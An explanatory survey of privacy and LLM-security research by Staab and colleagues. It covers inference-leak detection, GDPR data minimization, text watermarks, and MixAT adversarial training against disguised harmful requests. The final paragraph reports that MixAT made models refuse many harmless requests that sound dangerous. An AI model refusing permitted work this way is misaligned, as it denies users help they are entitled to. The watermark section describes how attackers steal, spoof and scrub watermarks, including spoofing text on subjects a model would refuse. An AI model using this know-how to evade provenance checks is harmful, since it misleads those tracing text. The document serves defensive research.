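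Current models are much better at noticing such clues, but the best ones run on someone else's servers. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether a detector can find groups of two to four details that reveal a fact only in combination. In one example, a guest asks for a juice box by the bed, a cold fridge and carbohydrate counts, which together suggest diabetes. The detector must also follow the sender's wishes about which facts to share. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a detector gets full credit only if it finds the complete group and names the right fact.

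GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4. The best model small enough for a home computer scored 24.2, and seven existing privacy tools all scored below 10. Four of the researchers scored 23.0 on 200 messages without help, and 53.7 with suggestions from Claude Opus 5. That was below the model's own 60.1 because they mostly accepted its suggestions and rarely found what it had missed. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on similar messages, scored 79.8 on a held-out set where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6. A good detector can therefore run locally, although nobody knows yet how well this one would do on real messages.

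### Collecting less data

Rewriting text leaves individuals to protect their own data, but European law also puts a duty on organizations. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimization, meaning that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. In *From Principle to Practice*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023) counted at least 166 fines for breaking this rule. The Dutch tax authority, for example, paid €2.75 million in a case where it had used applicants' citizenship to detect fraud in childcare benefits, although knowing whether they were residents would have worked just as well.

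The 2023 paper is about vertical minimization, which collects less about each person, for example an age range instead of an exact age. Horizontal minimization collects data from fewer people, which does nothing for those who remain in the dataset. To train a predictive model with vertical minimization, an organization first gathers a small, well-protected sample of full records and uses it to choose the ranges. Its forms then ask only for those ranges, both when it collects training data and when it uses the finished model, so a later leak can expose only coarse answers.

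The team's algorithm for choosing the ranges, Privacy-aware Tree (PAT), builds a decision tree, which sorts people into groups through questions such as whether they are over 63. An ordinary tree picks the questions that best separate the outcomes, say employed and unemployed. PAT also favours questions that leave each group mixed in its personal attributes. It measures mixing by Gini impurity, $G$, the chance that two randomly drawn members of a group differ. For a group $S$ it tries to minimize

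$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 2\,G_y(S)+\alpha\left(1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\sigma_p\,G_p(S)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $P$ is the set of personal attributes, and the factors 2 and $\sigma_p$ put all the impurities on the same scale. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to privacy. PAT then collects every cut-off in the tree. If one branch splits people at age 19 and another at 63, the form offers everyone three age ranges. The tree makes the same predictions from these ranges as from exact ages, so this last step does not reduce its accuracy.

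### What a thief could still learn

Staab and colleagues tested the method against eight kinds of attacker. All eight have the leaked records, know the ranges and have a small sample of full records. Two try to reconstruct the exact values, one of them only where the guess is most certain. Three already know other details about the person, in the worst case everything except one attribute. Another has two leaks covering the same people with different ranges. Of the last two, one tries to link partial records of the same person and the other tries to single someone out.

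One test used US census data to predict whether someone has a job. PAT reduced 196 possible answers across 16 attributes to 34, and the prediction error rose by only one percentage point. Everyone from 20 to 63 fell into one age range, and ten attributes, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary. An attacker trying to reconstruct the personal attributes was right 77% of the time. Always guessing the most common value is right 72.5% of the time, so the leaked data added less than five percentage points.

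Some people face a higher risk than this average suggests. Attackers who answered only when they were most certain made far fewer mistakes. In all four tests with two leaks, combining the leaks worked better than using either alone, so an organization that keeps changing its ranges could undo some of the protection. With one setting of PAT, 44 of the 223,531 people had a combination of answers that no one else shared. Giving privacy more weight reduced that number to 10. As with the text anonymizer, the evidence comes from particular attacks and does not guarantee privacy.

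Other methods protect data at different points. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *SoK* and compare these methods by who has to be trusted and what each one protects.

| Method | What the organization receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical minimization with PAT | Coarse records | No formal guarantee |
| Federated learning | Updates computed on each person's device | Updates can reveal the original data |
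| Central differential privacy | Full records | Protects only against attacks on the trained model |
| k-anonymity | Full records, which it coarsens before publishing | People in a group may all share the same sensitive fact |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Encrypted records | Training is practical only for simple models |

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result only by a limited amount. But it usually needs more people's data to reach the same accuracy, which conflicts with horizontal minimization. It does benefit from dropping irrelevant attributes, so an organization could collect coarse records and then train on them with differential privacy. Staab and colleagues suggested this combination in 2023, and their early experiments looked promising.

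## Watermarks on AI-written text and the security of released models

Much of Staab's other work since 2024 is about watermarks, in papers that Jovanović and Gloaguen led.

### How a green-list watermark works

In the most common design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the company that runs the model holds a secret key. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the key with the previous token (or the last few) to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split changes as the text goes on and looks random to anyone without the key. The program then adds a fixed amount, $\delta$, to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often.

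Suppose two words fit a sentence equally well, one green and one red. With $\delta = 2$, a common setting, the odds of the green word rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the model picks it 88% of the time. If only one word makes sense, the model will probably pick it whatever its colour. A reader sees nothing unusual, but over a few hundred tokens the surplus of green ones becomes large enough to detect.

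To check a text, the company uses the key to work out the lists again and counts the green tokens. If $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary, an ordinary text of $L$ tokens should contain about $\gamma L$ of them. If it contains $n$, the test score is

$$z=\frac{n-\gamma L}{\sqrt{L\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $L = 200$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, chance alone gives about 50 green tokens. A text with 80 has a $z$ of about 4.9. The one-sided p-value is $1-\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an unwatermarked text would score this high about once in two million times. Short texts are harder to judge. A 50-token text with the same 40% share of green tokens has a $z$ of about 2.4, below the threshold of 4 that several of these papers use.

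*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) gives the p-value as $\Phi(z)$. This must be a slip, because $\Phi(z)$ would be close to 1 for a watermarked text.

### Stealing a watermark

The 2024 paper describes two attacks. Spoofing puts a model's watermark on text the model did not write, which could make a company look responsible for someone else's abusive text. Scrubbing rewrites watermarked text so that the detector no longer recognises it. Jovanović and colleagues found that both attacks are much easier for an attacker who first learns roughly how the watermark behaves, which they call stealing it.

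Their attacker can send prompts to the watermarked model, read its answers, and write with another language model. The attacker knows which watermark design the company uses but not the key, and in the main experiments cannot use the company's detector. The attacker uses a large number of answers to estimate which tokens the key favours. Collecting these answers would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024.

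A spoofed text counted as a success only if it was well written and a detector set to mistakenly flag one ordinary text in 1,000 identified it as watermarked. Against the design that researchers had considered safest, spoofing succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. It worked equally well on harmful subjects that the watermarked model would have refused to write about. The team tested scrubbing on long texts of about 1,000 tokens. A standard paraphrasing program alone almost never removed the watermark, but with the stolen information it succeeded more than 80% of the time. The team attacked two versions of Llama 2 that it ran itself, not a commercial service.

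Researchers had believed that making a watermark harder to spoof must make it easier to scrub, and vice versa. If the green list depends on several previous tokens, an attacker has far more lists to learn, which makes spoofing harder. But changing one word then alters the lists for several of the tokens after it, which makes scrubbing easier. If the list depends on only one previous token, spoofing should be easier and scrubbing harder.

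Stealing undermines this because both attacks use the same information. A spoofer picks the tokens that are probably green, and a scrubber avoids them. The designs meant to resist scrubbing lost that advantage, and the boosted paraphraser scrubbed them more than 81% of the time on average. A design that used more previous tokens still gave some protection against spoofing, which succeeded in 54% to 77% of the main tests, but ordinary paraphrasing already scrubbed it about 80% of the time.

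The team remained "optimistic about the prospect of LLM watermarks" but wanted more research on attacks before companies relied on them. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024), Staab said that even the most advanced watermarks did not meet regulators' requirements.

### Recognising forgeries

Later the same year, the group found a way to detect spoofing, described in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024). A company with the key knows every token's colour, but a spoofer has seen only a limited sample of watermarked text and has to guess the colours in rare phrases. The green tokens in a forgery are therefore concentrated in common phrases, so the test measures the correlation, $S$, between whether a token is green and how common the phrase around it is.

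Genuine text can also show some correlation, because many common phrases have only one natural ending, which the watermark cannot change. To allow for this, the company gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text, lets it write a new continuation, and compares the two correlations. In its basic form the test is

$$Z=\frac{S_{\text{suspicious}}-S_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{1/T+1/T'}}$$

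where $T$ and $T'$ are the numbers of tokens in the two continuations. A value far from zero is evidence of forgery.

The team set the test to wrongly flag 1% of genuine texts as forgeries. With 500 tokens, it detected between 16% and 62% of forgeries, depending on the watermark and the spoofing method. With 3,000 tokens, it detected at least 91%. The company can join several texts from one source to reach that length, so the test is better suited to a campaign of fake texts than to a single forged message. It is designed for spoofers who learn from a sample, not for someone who changes a few words in a genuine watermarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that a spoofer who chooses more carefully what to learn might avoid leaving these traces.

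### Showing that someone used a dataset

Watermarks can also help publishers check whether a chatbot is using their articles without permission. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and pass the most relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. A correct answer is weak evidence that the chatbot used a publisher's article if other websites report the same facts.

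Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Ward*, propose that the publisher have a watermarked model reword each article before it goes online. Later, the publisher asks the suspected chatbot a question about each article. If the chatbot has been reading them, some of the green tokens carry over into its answers. One answer usually contains too little evidence, so Ward counts the green tokens in all the answers together. To reach a given $z$ with $L$ tokens in total, the share of green tokens must be at least

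$$\gamma+z\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{L}}$$

With 100 answers of 400 tokens each and $\gamma = 0.25$, a green share of 25.9% is enough for a $z$ of 4.

The team tested Ward on articles about invented events, which no model could have seen in training. It made 3,591 groups of four articles, with the same main facts in each group but a different language model writing each article. In the harder test, the chatbot's collection included several articles on the same events. Three other methods were unreliable there, both missing cases and making false accusations. Ward was right every time with all three models tested, even when the chatbot was told not to repeat its sources. It needed at most 80 articles and cost less than $1. Ward was also always right in another test with a real search system, which found the right article 93.6% of the time.

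Each setting had only five runs, but the p-values were far apart. The threshold was about $3\times10^{-5}$. The highest p-value for a chatbot that had used the articles was about $8\times10^{-10}$, and the lowest for one that had not was about 0.001.

The main drawback is that the publisher must have a language model reword every article in advance. GPT-4o rated the reworded articles almost as highly as the originals (0.898 against 0.903), but a newspaper may still not want its articles reworded. The method also doesn't help with articles that are already online.

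### Open models and diffusion models

Anyone who downloads an open model can turn off a watermark that works by changing how the model picks tokens, so the developer has to build the watermark into the model's parameters, for example by training the model to imitate a watermarked one. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) argue that such a watermark must also survive the ordinary changes users make to the model. They tested four existing methods and a variant of their own on Llama 2 7B.

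| Change to the model | Watermarked texts detected (range across methods) |
|---|---|
| None | 81–99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per parameter | 77–100% |
| Removal of half the parameters (four methods) | 76–100% |
| Equal blend with the original model | 15–93% |
| 500 steps of full training on mathematics | 18–87% |
| 500 steps of full training on general web text | 9–48% |

The detector was set to flag 5% of ordinary texts, so a 9% detection rate is hardly better than chance. Compression did little damage because it is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same. Further training did the most damage, and none of the methods reliably survived it.

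The watermark survived further training somewhat better when the model had learned it from more text. The team trained GPT-2, a small older model, to imitate a watermarked model on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 further training steps on mathematics, the detector recognised up to 96% of its texts, compared with 66% for the usual method. After the same amount of training on general text, the figures were 84% and 73%. This approach would be expensive on a large model, and it is unclear whether it would work as well.

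A later method, *OpenStamp* (2026), builds the watermark into the layer that turns the model's internal calculations into token scores. The paper reports that this watermark survives paraphrasing and further training better than earlier ones. But it leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work, so a company using the method cannot say how often it will wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated.

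Diffusion language models are a different problem. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. A green list that depends on the previous token is no use if that token is still blank. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, solve this by using the model's current probabilities for the blank. Let $G_{ab}$ be 1 if token $b$ is green after token $a$, and 0 otherwise. If $p_t(b)$ is the model's probability for $b$ at position $t$, the watermarked probability is proportional to

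$$p_t(b)\,\exp\!\Big(\delta\sum_a p_{t-1}(a)\,G_{ab}+\delta\sum_c p_{t+1}(c)\,G_{bc}\Big)$$

The first sum is the chance that $b$ will be green, and the second is the chance that choosing $b$ will make the next token green. The usual detector works unchanged.

On two diffusion models, the detector recognised 99% of watermarked texts of roughly 200 to 300 tokens while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. For a simpler version, which adds the watermark only where the previous tokens are already in place, the detection rate was 49% to 83%. The new watermark remained easy to detect even when up to 30% of the words were randomly changed, though paraphrasing and translation weakened it. It also lowered one model's average score on standard tests from 59.4% to between 53.7% and 56.0%, depending on the settings. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes research on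 this kind of watermark as just beginning.

### Who uses watermarks, and what the law requires

When Jovanović and colleagues published the stealing attack, they knew of no company that watermarked its models' text, but a company could have done so secretly. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues therefore designed three tests to detect watermarks from a model's ordinary answers alone (*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, 2024).

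To test for green lists, the researchers prompt the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list of four. They vary the start of the sentence and, separately, a run of digits just before the gap. The digits should have little effect on an ordinary model's choice, but in a watermarked model they change the green list. A particular digit will therefore make the watermarked model more or less likely to choose a certain fruit, however the sentence begins.

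Another kind of watermark leaves the probabilities alone and uses the key to make the random choices. The key is a fixed list of random numbers, and each answer starts at a random place in it. If the list has $K$ entries, the same prompt can produce at most $K$ different answers, and $n$ requests will produce on average

$$K\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

With 256 entries, 1,000 requests for a story give about 251 different openings, while an ordinary model would give 1,000. The last test is for watermarks that switch off when a sequence of tokens has appeared recently. It checks whether this changes the model's choice between two fruits.

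The three tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10, respectively. On seven open models, each test's typical result was positive only when the model had the kind of watermark it was designed to detect. The team found no sign of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, although a completely new design could have escaped all three tests. The tests can also help an attacker, since stealing a watermark requires knowing which design the company uses.

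Google released its own text watermark, SynthID-Text, after the first version of this study, and the team's tests could detect that too. The final version of the forgery paper (2025) states that green-list watermarks were the only kind in prominent consumer models. *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, names Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had deployed watermarks, but it does not say that both did so for text.

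The EU's AI Act, which requires developers to watermark AI-generated content, has since pushed more companies to act. Companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to do this. In a 2026 post on his personal blog, Sean Goedecke quotes the code's requirement that it be "difficult for [the watermark] to be separated from the content". According to *Understanding Anthropic's AI Watermark* (2026), on the personal blog AkitaOnRails, Anthropic signed the code in July 2026, as one of about 190 signatories. It now watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe.

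Both bloggers argue that text watermarks are easy to remove, and AkitaOnRails recommends having another model rewrite the text. This is probably true of short texts, but the evidence is weaker for long ones. In the stealing paper's main tests, rewriting by ChatGPT removed the strongest watermark while keeping the meaning in only 16% to 20% of cases. Those tests used a 2024 version of ChatGPT and Llama 2, so they are weak evidence of how well Claude's watermark would survive rewriting by a current model. Someone who wants to avoid a watermark can also use an open model without one, so the legal duty is more likely to identify text from people who are not trying to hide its origin.

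### The security of released models

Several papers that Staab co-wrote show that a released model can change its behaviour after users compress or retrain it. Staab also co-wrote *MixAT* (2025), which describes a way to train models to refuse harmful requests even when someone disguises them. Training on reworded requests resembles real attacks, but finding strong disguises can be slow. A faster method makes small changes to the numbers that represent a request inside the model, but these changes rarely correspond to real text. MixAT rewords a request first and then changes the numbers, so the model trains on a wider range of disguises with little extra computation.

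In the paper, a defence counts as broken on a request if any one of several attacks succeeds. By that strict measure, attacks succeeded on every request against Zephyr-7B, a small open model, when it had no added defence. Earlier training methods reduced the success rate to between 52.5% and 97.5%, and MixAT reduced it to 15%. The percentages suggest only 40 requests were used, so 15% would be six. The abstract gives the attack success rate against earlier defences as above 50%, but for one of them it was 40% on another model, Llama 3 8B.

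MixAT hardly changed Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test, but it made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zephyr's score for answering these fell from 98.8% to 74.0%, and Llama 3's fell from 98.0% to 40.0%.
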